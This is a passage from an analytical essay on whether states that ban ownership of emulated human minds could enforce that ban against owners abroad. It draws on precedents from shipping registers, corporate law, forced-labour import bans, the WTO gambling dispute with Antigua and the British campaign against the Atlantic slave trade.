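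The advantage Shulman had in mind comes from "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly accept deletion for the sake of the group. It doesn't come from ownership either. Such a group could save a copy at its most alert, start it afresh for each short task, and test teaching methods on thousands of copies, keeping only the best. Shulman thinks the saved copies alone might multiply output severalfold. He also thinks such groups would be harder to deter in war, because losing 90 per cent of their members would seem to them like routine deletion.

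A state that protects emulations could also have superorganisms if the members were willing and its law accepted their consent. Hanson doubts that it would need them. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains, because an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. He adds that a group loses what its other copies have learned in different jobs if it keeps going back to one saved copy. So a state that respected such agreements might give up little growth by banning ownership of emulations.

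Hanson bases his claim of monthly doubling on how long factories take to produce their own weight in goods, and on earlier jumps in growth when people took up farming and then industry. Caplan disputes it, calling it Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that each doubling would run into new bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In the last row of the table, the host grows at that doubled rate, 6 per cent a year instead of 3, and takes 240 years to catch up.

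Physical limits make ten doublings in one small country hard to imagine. Luxembourg produces a little under 0.1 per cent of world output. If it grew until it used as much electricity as the whole world does today, about 3.5 terawatts, it would give off about 1,350 watts of heat per square metre of its territory, more than the midday sun delivers. Long before then it would have to expand abroad, and other governments could refuse to let it. It would also need hardware from countries that might refuse to sell.

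### If investors can move their money

These calculations assume that each country grows by reinvesting its own output. If investors can send their money anywhere, the permissive host doesn't have to outgrow the other countries, because investors in those countries can pay for its expansion.

When an economy grows very quickly, a country's share of the world's capital soon depends far more on where people build new data centres than on where the old ones are. Suppose again that the host has 1 per cent of the world's productive capital and that the world's total doubles every month. If the world starts with 100 units, it will have 200 after a month. If investors put all the new capital into the host, it would then have 101 units, more than the rest of the world combined. If they put 60 per cent of new capital there, the host would take three months to pass half of the total. If they put in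 10 per cent, its share would rise towards 10 per cent but never exceed it.

However, investors would need a reason to choose the host. At an *s* of 0.3, they would lose money by building there. At an *s* of 3, they might move so quickly that legislators in protecting states would see investment leaving within weeks of passing a law.

But a country that attracts foreign capital doesn't get all the income from it. Foreign companies produce so much of Ireland's official output that the Irish statistics office publishes an adjusted measure of national income, which is a little over half of GDP. A country that hosted many foreign-owned emulations might likewise have an enormous GDP while much of the profit went to shareholders in states that protect emulations. It would then have less to spend on an army than Shulman's scenario suggests, and the shareholders would still be subject to their own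 governments' laws.

### Ships, companies and taxes

Shipping is the closest precedent, because owners can register a ship in another country without changing its route. More than 70 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage is registered outside the owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a little under half of the total.

Safety rules did not collapse as a result. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect ships in their ports whatever flag they flew, and to detain dangerous ones. Ships registered in Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do well in those inspections. The insurer Allianz counted 27 ships lost worldwide in 2024, down from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s, although better navigation and ship design also helped.

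Rules on sailors' pay, by contrast, became looser. In the mid-1980s Norwegian owners moved much of their fleet to foreign flags. Norway responded in 1987 by opening a second register, which let them fly the Norwegian flag while paying foreign crews at the rates of their home countries. Denmark opened a similar register in 1988 and Germany in 1989. An international convention on working conditions at sea came into force in 2013, and port inspectors can now detain ships that break it, but it did not bring back Norwegian wages for foreign crews.

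European governments acted first on oil because it washed up on their own beaches, whereas a Filipino sailor's low wages did them no harm. An owned emulation's suffering would likewise stay in the permissive host country. Norway's response suggests that a protecting state under pressure might keep its law for most emulations but open a special register that let employers use foreign-made copies with weaker protections, which would be easier to defend to voters than repeal.

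Company law shows how competition between jurisdictions can raise standards. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which earns more than $1 billion a year from company fees. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware attracted managers by weakening shareholders' rights, and he called the competition a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so managers had a reason to choose good law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth slightly more than others, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the difference had disappeared by the late 1990s. In March 2025, after several companies had left or threatened to leave, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners.

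Winter's mechanism works only if the people the law protects can refuse to take part. Investors can refuse to buy shares, but the accountant can't stop someone from starting her file. Volunteers can refuse to be scanned, so competition might improve the terms hosts offer them, at least until the hosts have enough files.

Corporate tax is the clearest case of governments undercutting one another. Across more than 100 jurisdictions, the average rate fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2023, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But revenue held up as a share of national income in the average OECD country, partly because governments removed exemptions as they cut rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. If a tax haven charges less than the minimum, another country can collect the difference,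 so the haven gains little from the lower rate. The agreement has been hard to maintain, and in January 2026 its members exempted American multinationals from its main rules.

Legislators can weaken an emulation's rights a little at a time, just as they can lower a tax rate. They could, for instance, lengthen her notice period or let an employer hold her backups. This gradual weakening seems a more realistic danger than a single vote to bring back slavery.

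### When strict rules spread instead

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they did not want to lose a large market. In 1990 Congress raised national standards towards California's. Manufacturers who had already paid to make cleaner cars had little reason to resist, since the same rules would now bind their competitors. But California needed federal permission to set its own limits, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked approval for several of its newer vehicle rules.

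The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. She argues that a jurisdiction can set standards for the world if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules also have to apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and companies have to find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions. For example, Apple gave its new iPhones a USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, a year before European law required one.

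Emulations fit the last two conditions badly. An owner could sell work by free emulations to Europe and work by enslaved ones to everyone else, using the same software and much the same hardware. And if a law covers only the emulations within a state's territory, they can leave. A rule that anyone selling accounting work in Europe must use free emulations would avoid that problem, because the customers stay where they are. But European regulators would have to verify where the work came from, which would be hard because a tax return looks the same whoever prepared it.

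Europe's rules for laying hens may be a better guide. The EU banned small, bare battery cages in 2012 but did not require imported eggs to meet the same standard. Foreign producers could undercut European ones with eggs from cages that are illegal in Europe, but the EU kept the ban. Fresh eggs are costly to transport, which limited the competition, whereas an emulation's work costs almost nothing to send. Still, the case shows that a legislature can keep a protection even while its citizens buy imports that don't meet it.

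### How competition might erode protections for digital minds

Later writers have made similar arguments about digital minds in general. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect cheap copying to push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. They also warn that economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very frequently, since they can immediately replace them with the newest version. This pressure exists within a single country, and it adds to *s* in any state that forbids such erasure, because employers there must keep using older minds or pay for their retirement.

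Meditations on Digital Minds' *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* states most directly that competition will erode costly protections over time. The essay also describes developers who would each treat digital minds better if they were sure their rivals would too. It proposes that governments penalize developers who forgo protections and enforce agreements between developers. This could work within one country, but companies in different countries have no common government to do it. Shulman concludes that only some form of global governance could restrain the competition. That seems too strong if *s* is small, because even modest trade barriers would then make ownership unprofitable.

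The essay also points out that digital minds will be cheap to copy but may not be cheap to protect, so a state might have to limit their number to what its officials could look after. That limit would slow the state's growth and move it closer to the countries in the first row of the growth table, which ban emulations and don't grow. Shulman suggests that copies of a trusted emulation could do the policing, with perhaps one copy for each of the other residents. If the copies ran as fast as the workers they watched, they would double the hardware bill and add 1 to *s*, more than the whole cost of going offshore in the example. One inspector for every ten workers would add only 0.1.

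## Reaching owners, customers and payments from outside

In the cost comparison, *e* stood for the penalties and trade barriers an offshore owner must allow for. How high a protecting state can raise *e* depends on who and what its officials can reach without entering the permissive host.

Suppose an insurance company in a protecting state sends its contracts to a legal services firm in a permissive host. The firm owns an emulated lawyer, who was a citizen of the protecting state before her scan, and runs copies of her to check and redraft the contracts. The protecting state's police can't enter the building where she runs. But the insurer's managers live in the protecting state, the firm's owner may want to visit it, the finished contracts enter it over the network, and the insurer's bank has to send the payment abroad.

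### Prosecuting the owner and the buyer

A state may generally punish its own nationals for what they do abroad. Britain used this power in the nineteenth century against subjects who dealt in slaves overseas. If the firm's owner is a citizen of the protecting state, its parliament can make it a crime for him to own the lawyer anywhere in the world.

If he is a foreigner, prosecutors could rely on his victim's nationality instead, which is more controversial. Turkey's penal code allowed this in the *Lotus* case, though the court upheld the prosecution for a different reason. France now claims jurisdiction over any serious crime against a French national abroad. Such a law would protect the emulated lawyer only if she were still a citizen, but her human original has died, and citizenship normally ends at death. The protecting state would have to declare that emulations inherit their originals'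 nationality. An owner who made a million copies of her would then create a million citizens, and a government might hesitate to promise them all passports and votes.

American law avoids this difficulty because its jurisdiction depends only on the offender. Since 2008, section 1596 of the federal criminal code, printed in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has let federal courts try forced labour, trafficking and several related crimes committed abroad. The suspect must be an American national, a permanent resident or present in the United States, so a foreign owner could be tried even if he was only changing planes there. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the section to Damion Baston, a Jamaican, and made him compensate a woman he had forced into prostitution in Australia. A protecting state that copied the section would need to specify that emulations count as victims.

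It would also work better without one of the section's limits. American prosecutors may not charge someone whom a foreign government has already prosecuted for the same conduct, unless the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General approves. A permissive host could exploit this by charging the owners with a technical offence and imposing a token fine.

The insurer's managers are easier to reach because they live in the protecting state. American law already punishes anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that uses forced labour. But in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Congolese miners and their families against Apple, Tesla and other technology companies, holding that a company doesn't join a venture with mine operators by buying cobalt through a global supply chain. An insurer that sent its contracts straight to the firm would be more exposed, so its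 advisers would probably tell it to buy through a broker. The insurer could also move its contracts department to a locally staffed subsidiary in a third country.

The protecting state could respond with a law like Britain's Bribery Act of 2010. A company that does business in Britain is liable if anyone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million to settle a British case that included bribery by its agents in several countries. Under a similar law, using a broker or a foreign subsidiary would do much less to protect the insurer from liability.

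The owner is harder to catch if he stays out of the protecting state. Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) explains that American investigators need the host government's consent to work on its territory. Many extradition treaties also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and it isn't a crime in a permissive host. The report finds few recent cases and raises the possibility that the obstacles have become too great. Few cases could also mean that prosecutors prefer charges with some connection to home, but that preference would do little to help the emulated lawyer. Her owner could take another nationality and avoid countries likely to arrest him or hand him over, though he would have to give up some travel and perhaps a house or a bank account in the protecting state.

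### Ordering a cloud company to hand over the file

The legal services firm may rent its computers from a cloud company that has offices in the protecting state. American prosecutors tested their power over such companies in December 2013, when they obtained a warrant from a New York judge for emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft had stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

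A similar law could make the cloud company hand over the emulated lawyer's mind file, but this wouldn't free her. The police would have one more copy, which they could start as a free person and ask to testify, while the firm's copies went on working. To stop their work, a court would have to order the company to suspend the firm's account and preserve the files, because deleting them would kill the people the order was meant to help.

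The owner could respond by moving to a provider with no business in the protecting state. A cloud company that wanted to keep such customers might give up control of its foreign data centres. Microsoft tried this in Germany, where from 2016 a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data and Microsoft's staff could not see it without permission. The service cost more and offered fewer features, and Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it in 2018. A protecting state that was home to the largest cloud companies could therefore cause an owner real trouble, especially if few other firms could supply enough hardware. A small protecting state with no cloud industry would have almost no companies to which it could send the order.

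### Escaping into a new company

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that no single government can regulate who controls companies, because companies can too easily change which jurisdiction's law governs them. A company can sell everything it owns to a new company in another country, merge with one, or in many places convert itself into one by filing a form. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company take on a second nationality while keeping its first, so it can leave quickly if its original home becomes hostile. LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that all except China and Japan let companies move both in and out.

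He worries most about companies controlled by software, with no human in charge. He expects them to "assume the nationality of the least regulated jurisdiction" while doing business everywhere. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) includes an uploaded human mind among the things that could control such a company. The legal services firm's owner might disappear from the records by putting a loyal emulation in charge. If the protecting state then blacklisted the firm, the emulation could transfer the mind files to a new firm overnight, and the insurer would receive an email with new bank details.

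That would defeat a blacklist, but not a law against buying owned emulations' work from anyone. LoPucki mostly describes entity law, which covers matters such as who may run a company and what it has to disclose. Governments usually leave those matters to the country of registration, but they apply their own laws to others. For example, a Delaware company with a shop in California has to pay California's minimum wage. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever a foreign company keeps on its territory and can make compliance a condition of doing business there.

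*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to put software in control of a company under existing American statutes. Bayern thinks that if one state's courts allowed this, other states would almost certainly recognise the company. But he says it would still face outside regulation, and a state could sue to dissolve it.

Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, argues that states aren't racing to the bottom for this business, because the ordinary limited liability company is already so lightly regulated that a laxer version wouldn't attract anyone. This is weak reassurance, since it means the rules were already about as loose as they could be. His account of the Ooki DAO is more useful. A DAO is an online organisation whose members vote through software on a blockchain. Ooki's founders expected that form to put their trading platform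 beyond the reach of American regulators, but in June 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against the DAO, fined it about $640,000 and ordered it to shut its website. A court can therefore rule against an organisation that has no headquarters, though collecting the fine may be harder.

An owner also has to get the profits out. If he gives up every legal link to the firm, he also gives up his legal right to its money. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman asked 54 company-formation agents in 22 countries for an anonymous company. Of the 45 who gave a valid reply, 17 would form one without proof of identity, but only two of those would also provide an anonymous bank account. In 2021 Congress required most American companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, a reform that LoPucki had thought politically hopeless, but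 in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Banks still have to ask their customers who they are, so a protecting state would probably learn more from banks than from a company register.

### Banning imports made by forced labour

Since 1930, American law has barred imports made by forced labour. Customs officers used to need evidence about particular goods, which is hard to collect in a country that doesn't want them there. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, officers presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list. The importer must prove otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence".

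By August 2025 American customs officers had stopped about 16,700 shipments worth $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them. Most of the goods by value came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand rather than directly from China, because a solar panel assembled in Malaysia may contain silicon from Xinjiang. In 2023 researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found that some large solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains, one free of Xinjiang materials for the United States and others for everyone else. Laboratory tests published in 2024 detected traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19 per cent of a sample of goods on sale at American and other retailers.

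A protecting state could presume that all legal work from a permissive host came from owned emulations. The firm might respond as the solar companies did, by hiring lawyers who are not owned to serve the insurer and using the emulated lawyer for customers elsewhere. The insurer would then comply fully with the law, but the emulated lawyer might work as many hours as before.

The European Union's forced labour regulation applies from December 2027. It covers goods from every country, including those made in the EU, but officials have to establish each violation. It uses a 1930 convention's definition of forced labour, which covers only work that is done "under the menace of any penalty" and that the worker didn't volunteer for. The emulated lawyer might not meet that definition if her owner tricks each copy into believing she is a free employee. A protecting state should therefore ban the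 work of owned emulations, whether or not anyone threatened them.

California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, shows how a sales ban can depend on the way a producer treats its animals. It forbids the sale of pork from the offspring of a sow kept in less than 24 square feet, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, and pig farmers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, noting that it treated farmers inside and outside California alike. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that prices of the affected cuts in California rose by about 20 per cent on average.

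California's pork ban covers whole cuts but not sausages or a pizza with ham on it. Legal work is nearly always part of something else. If the insurer moved its whole contracts department abroad, it could import finished insurance policies that the emulated lawyer had helped to write, much as a California shop can sell the pizza. To prevent this, a ban on her work would also have to cover products made with it.

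### Why services are harder to stop

The American and European bans apply to goods. The EU's regulation defines a product as something that people extract, harvest, produce or manufacture, which hardly describes legal advice. Customs officers can open a container or send cotton to a laboratory, where the fibre's chemistry may show where it grew, but they cannot tell who wrote a contract from its wording.

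Some laws do cover services. Germany's supply chain act, in force since 2023, requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country to look for forced labour behind the goods and services they buy. But companies normally have to examine only their direct suppliers, and look further up the supply chain only if they have specific grounds for concern. If the insurer bought through a broker and received no complaints, it would have little to investigate.

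The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the insurer's arrangement. It applies to companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". One of its recitals gives the example of a European company contracting out work to a foreign company that uses a high-risk AI system. An emulation would probably fit the act's broad definition of an AI system. But the act is meant to protect the people affected by the output, so a European protecting state could borrow its rule about reach but would have to write its own rules about ownership.

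It would also have to deal with the loopholes described in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025). A company could run its AI system abroad, have a person there make a decision from the results and send it to Europe, and then argue that Europeans are using a human decision rather than an AI system's output. It could also pass the results through ordinary software first. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the act adds up to 17 per cent to development costs, and expect this to be enough to make firms look for ways around it. The owner of the emulated lawyer has a much stronger motive, because in the example where *s* is 3, freeing her would add three times her hardware cost to every hour of work.

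The legal services firm could use the same trick by hiring 40 human lawyers in the permissive host to sign everything she writes. The protecting state could close this loophole by banning any work that owned emulations did "wholly or in part", but its officials would still have to prove that emulations did the work. They could start with the volume, since 40 lawyers working eight hours each would have less than two minutes per contract if the firm sent out 10,000 a day. The firm could then say that ordinary AI software wrote the drafts. To disprove that, an inspector would need access to the data centre or a witness from inside it.

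The harder a breach is to prove, the larger the fine has to be to deter it. Suppose that hardware costs $5 an hour, *s* is 3 and the firm passes on its whole saving of 2.3 times the hardware cost, or $11.50 an hour. An insurer that buys a million hours a year then saves $11.5 million. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, a fine of just over $23 million would outweigh that saving on average. If the chance is 5 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $230 million. The AI Act's heaviest penalty for a large company is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be enough only if the insurer's turnover were above $3.3 billion. A smaller insurer would still gain on average.

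A protecting state could also tax the work without needing proof of how each contract came about. Since 1998 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 of the 166 members had joined a separate pact that bans such duties permanently, so the option is open mainly to the rest. In the example where *s* is 3, a free emulation's work costs 4.0 and an owned one's 1.7, so it would take a duty of about 135 per cent to cancel the difference. A duty on every service from the permissive host would also affect human lawyers there.

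### How the United States cut off Antigua's gambling industry

In the 1990s Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, began licensing websites that took bets from Americans. The bets were legal in Antigua but illegal in most of the United States. By Antigua's count, the industry had 119 licensed operators and about 3,000 employees at its peak in 1999.

American prosecutors went after the owners first. Jay Cohen, an American who had helped to found a betting site in Antigua, flew home to contest the charges. A jury convicted him in 2000 and a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison. His co-defendants who stayed abroad avoided trial. In 2002 the New York attorney general persuaded Citibank to block payments to gambling sites on its credit cards, and persuaded PayPal to stop serving the sites. Antigua said that by 2003 its industry had shrunk to 28 operators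 with fewer than 500 employees. Competition from Costa Rica and other hosts probably caused some of the decline.

That year Antigua complained to the WTO. The United States had promised to open its market in "other recreational services", apparently without its negotiators noticing that this included gambling. According to Public Citizen, an American campaign group, the government's lawyers denied making any such commitment and expected to win easily. The WTO's first ruling, in November 2004, went against the United States. The government had also argued that its bans were necessary to protect public morals, but the panel rejected this because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to discuss less restrictive measures, according to a summary by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners.

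In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed. It accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals, and said that the United States did not have to negotiate with Antigua first. But the United States still lost, because it had not shown that it applied the bans equally to foreign and American companies. Another American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet.

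Under this ruling, a protecting state that forbids owned emulations at home and refuses their work from abroad has a good argument that it is defending public morals. It would weaken that argument if it copied Norway's second shipping register by letting employers at home use foreign-made emulations with fewer rights. The permissive host could then cite that exception, just as Antigua cited horse racing.

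The United States kept its market closed after losing. On 30 September 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most payments for illegal online bets and required regulators to make banks and card networks block them. PartyGaming, a London-listed company that made most of its money from Americans, stopped serving them within two weeks, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In January 2007 American police arrested the two Canadian founders of Neteller, which processed payments for many gambling sites. Neteller had already begun to lose American business and soon left the American market.

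Other companies stayed and took over their customers. Prosecutors later accused PokerStars and its rivals of disguising gambling payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery, and of investing in small American banks that would process the payments. PokerStars paid $731 million in 2012 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. The law therefore drove out companies with shareholders and reputations to protect, and left the market to those more willing to take risks. In 2022 the American casino industry's lobby estimated that Americans were still betting about $64 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. Since 2018 most American states have legalised sports betting.

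Antigua asked the WTO for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the United States suggested $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year and allowed Antigua to collect it by ignoring American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua has never done so. Without interest, the uncollected total will be about $400 million by the end of 2026. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the US trade representative's page on the dispute, still lists its status as "Pending".

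A small country has good reasons not to use such an award. Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba* reports that Antigua had planned to support a United Nations resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, but the State Department warned that this could endanger talks about visas for Antiguans. Prime Minister Gaston Browne said his government had changed its position as a result. A permissive host of Antigua's size would be open to the same pressure over its emulation laws.

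A WTO complaint would also have less chance of a final ruling today. The Appellate Body has no judges and has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses at the first stage can stop the process by appealing. Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the appointment of new judges for the hundredth time in September 2026. Trade law is therefore less of an obstacle for states that protect emulations and want to close their markets, but it also gives them less help if a powerful host retaliates.

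### Which tools could end the trade

Prosecution and market bans would mostly make owning emulations less convenient and more expensive. Some owners would give up travel, and others would hire wrappers, brokers and lawyers. If free emulations are nearly as cheap as owned ones, these burdens could make the business pointless. But at an *s* of 3, an owner could absorb most of them and still undercut the free competition, unless officials found a way to prove where the work came from.

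A payments ban could do more, because a few banks and card networks handle most international payments and have more to lose than the owner does. The United States could impose the strongest ban, since banks usually settle dollar payments through New York. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion in penalties for moving dollars on behalf of customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Facing a similar penalty, the insurer's bank would probably refuse to send money to anyone in the permissive host, without waiting for proof about particular contracts.

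The firm could use an exception in American sanctions law that protects trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Regulators say the exception does not cover work made to order, so the insurer could not commission a contract from the emulated lawyer. But the firm could have her write a library of standard contracts and offer it to anyone. Her owner could also ask for payment in cryptocurrency, though a regulated insurer would have trouble explaining that to its auditors.

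If most of a small host's customers live in protecting states, a payments ban combined with a presumption against all work from the host could end its export business. Antigua was vulnerable because it sold mainly to Americans. Xinjiang's silicon producers were less vulnerable because they could sell to the rest of China, as could a Chinese owner of emulations. If the United States were the permissive host, other countries could stop buying from it, but they could not cut it off from the dollar and would find it hard to stop using its cloud companies.

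Even if other governments blocked all of the firm's foreign sales, it would still own the emulated lawyer. The firm's owner could put her to work for himself or for local customers, or pause her and keep the file until some government reopened its market.

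## Enforcing freedom abroad by force and treaty: the slave trade and the inspection of data centres

A protecting state that can't stop the firm from owning the emulated lawyer might still free her if she reaches its territory or its officials reach the computers she runs on. Britain tried both approaches with slaves, and found it far harder to free those outside its territory than those who reached it.

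### Free soil

Lord Mansfield freed the slave James Somerset in 1772 because Somerset was in England. Charles Stewart had bought him in America, where the law allowed it, but English law did not let Stewart ship him out of the country for sale. The report of the King's Bench case *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772) shows that Mansfield had tried to avoid ruling. He reckoned that freeing every slave in England would cost their owners more than £700,000, and pointed out that Stewart could end the case by letting Somerset go.

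The judgment did less than many people believed. Mansfield said in 1785 that it only prevented masters from forcing slaves to leave the country. The historian Miranda Kaufmann's *English Common Law, Slavery and* (2008) describes how some masters still forced slaves to leave. In 1799 John Hamlet could not get a court to examine his detention, and he went back to his master, a Jamaican trader.

Slaves could also reach free soil by rebelling. In November 1841, 19 of the slaves on the American brig *Creole*, bound from Virginia to New Orleans, overpowered the crew. They headed for Nassau in the Bahamas because they knew that British officials there had freed the slaves from another American ship the year before. The officials freed the other slaves straight away, but held the 19 until a court ruled that people illegally kept as slaves could use force to escape. Three women and two children stayed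 on board, and traders sold them in New Orleans. Britain refused to hand anyone back, but had to compensate the owners after an arbitration in the 1850s.

Freedom gained this way did not always last. Grace James came to England from Antigua with her owner, Mrs Allan, in 1822 and returned with her the next year. Auchmuty, in *The Slave, Grace (1827)*, writes that she went back voluntarily, while Kaufmann says that Mrs Allan took her against her will. In 1825 a customs officer in Antigua seized her on the ground that the Allans had imported her illegally. Lord Stowell, the senior English admiralty judge, ruled in 1827 that England could not alter Antigua's law and that her slavery had revived when she returned. One of Somerset's lawyers had argued against the idea that slavery could be merely "suspended during the pleasure of the master". After Stowell retired, his successor, who had argued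 Grace's side of the case, refused to send her back to the Allans and gave them damages instead, according to the Law Gazette.

Suppose the firm runs one instance of the emulated lawyer at the insurer's office for a week to sit in on meetings. She tells a clerk that she wants to leave, the clerk finds a solicitor, and a judge frees her. Stewart could not replace Somerset with a copy, but the firm has lost only one of perhaps thousands of instances and can replace her in the time it takes to start a file. If she later returned to the permissive host to give evidence, a judge there could follow Stowell and return her to the firm, so she would do better to testify by video.

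A paused emulation is in a worse position to gain its freedom than a slave in a ship's hold. The enslaved people on the *Creole* could see Nassau and were visible to local people in small boats. If the firm keeps an encrypted backup of the lawyer in the protecting state, a court there might be willing to free her, but she can't ask it to, and perhaps nobody outside the firm knows she is there.

An emulation has one means of escape that Somerset lacked, which is to send a copy of herself. A protecting state could set up a server that accepted any mind file and started the person in it as a free citizen. Sending the lawyer's file over a network could take months, though, and the firm would probably notice. A sympathetic technician carrying the file out on a few suitcases of hard drives would be more likely to succeed. Either way, the instance who arranged the escape would still belong to the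 firm, which might punish her for it. The freed copy would remember planning the escape and know that someone exactly like her had stayed behind.

The protecting state would have to be careful about what it promised. At the 2026 essay's prices, storing one file costs $40,000 a month, so storing a thousand refugees without running them would cost $480 million a year. A hostile owner could also overwhelm the server by sending a million copies of one person. The state could store identical copies once, but it would have to decide whether it owed freedom to one person or to a million.

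### Stopping ships at sea

Free soil helps only those who reach it. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then tried to end other countries' slave trades. During the war with Napoleon it could lawfully search enemy ships, and it hoped to keep searching foreign ships after the war.

In March 1816 a Royal Navy cutter chased the French ship *Le Louis* off what is now Liberia. Eight British sailors and three Frenchmen died in the fight, and a British court in Sierra Leone confiscated the ship. The French owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty. The ship had no slaves on board, but the navy's lawyers tried to prove that she was a slaver. According to the law report, they pointed to her large stock of water and beans, the irons that her cargo list did not itemise, and the platforms below deck.

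The judge was Sir William Scott, who later became Lord Stowell and ruled against Grace James. Although he opposed slavery, he gave the ship back. Securing Europe's *The 'melancholy transaction'. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* explains that the British government had wanted to treat slavers as pirates, whom any state may seize. Scott replied that pirates attack anyone they meet, whereas slavers did business with particular countries and frightened nobody else. He would not let Britain free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states". International law textbooks still cite the case for the rule that a navy should leave foreign ships alone on the high seas, as Helfman notes in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (2006).

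So Britain had to ask each country for permission to search its ships. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands granted this by treaty, though Portugal at first agreed only north of the equator. Mixed courts, with one judge from each country, decided whether to confiscate a captured ship. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would decide.

France and the United States refused to let the British navy search their ships, so slavers bought or forged French or American papers. France signed a search agreement in 1831, but popular anger at British searches led to its suspension in 1845. This is the closest historical parallel to the argument about permissive hosts, because for decades a slaver needed only one country's flag that protected the ship from British searches.

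*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. By the usual count, the patrols seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put the number of people shipped across the Atlantic at 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in all. That is about 14 people shipped for every one the navy freed. Those it freed often had to work for years as unpaid apprentices or join the British army.

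The navy could seize more slave ships once Britain persuaded other governments to accept "equipment clauses". Under the early treaties, officers could seize a ship only if slaves were on board, so captains kept their captives ashore until the patrol had gone. The new clauses let officers seize a ship without slaves on board if it carried shackles, spare planks for a slave deck, or far more water than its crew could drink. The owner then had to prove he had an innocent reason for carrying them.

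### Why Brazil stopped importing slaves

By the 1840s most of the remaining slave trade went to Brazil. Brazil had agreed in an 1826 treaty to treat slave trading as piracy, and it made the trade a crime in 1831. But it hardly enforced the law, and imports of slaves boomed as Europeans bought more coffee, sugar and cotton.

In 1839 Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, gave up waiting for a stronger treaty with Portugal and asked Parliament to let the navy seize Portuguese slave ships without one. He needed an act so that naval officers could not be sued for illegal seizure. The Duke of Wellington cited *Le Louis* against the bill, and the Lords rejected it, then passed a second version. In 1845, after Brazil had let its search treaty lapse, the Aberdeen Act did the same for Brazilian ships, relying on the word "piracy" in the treaty of 1826.

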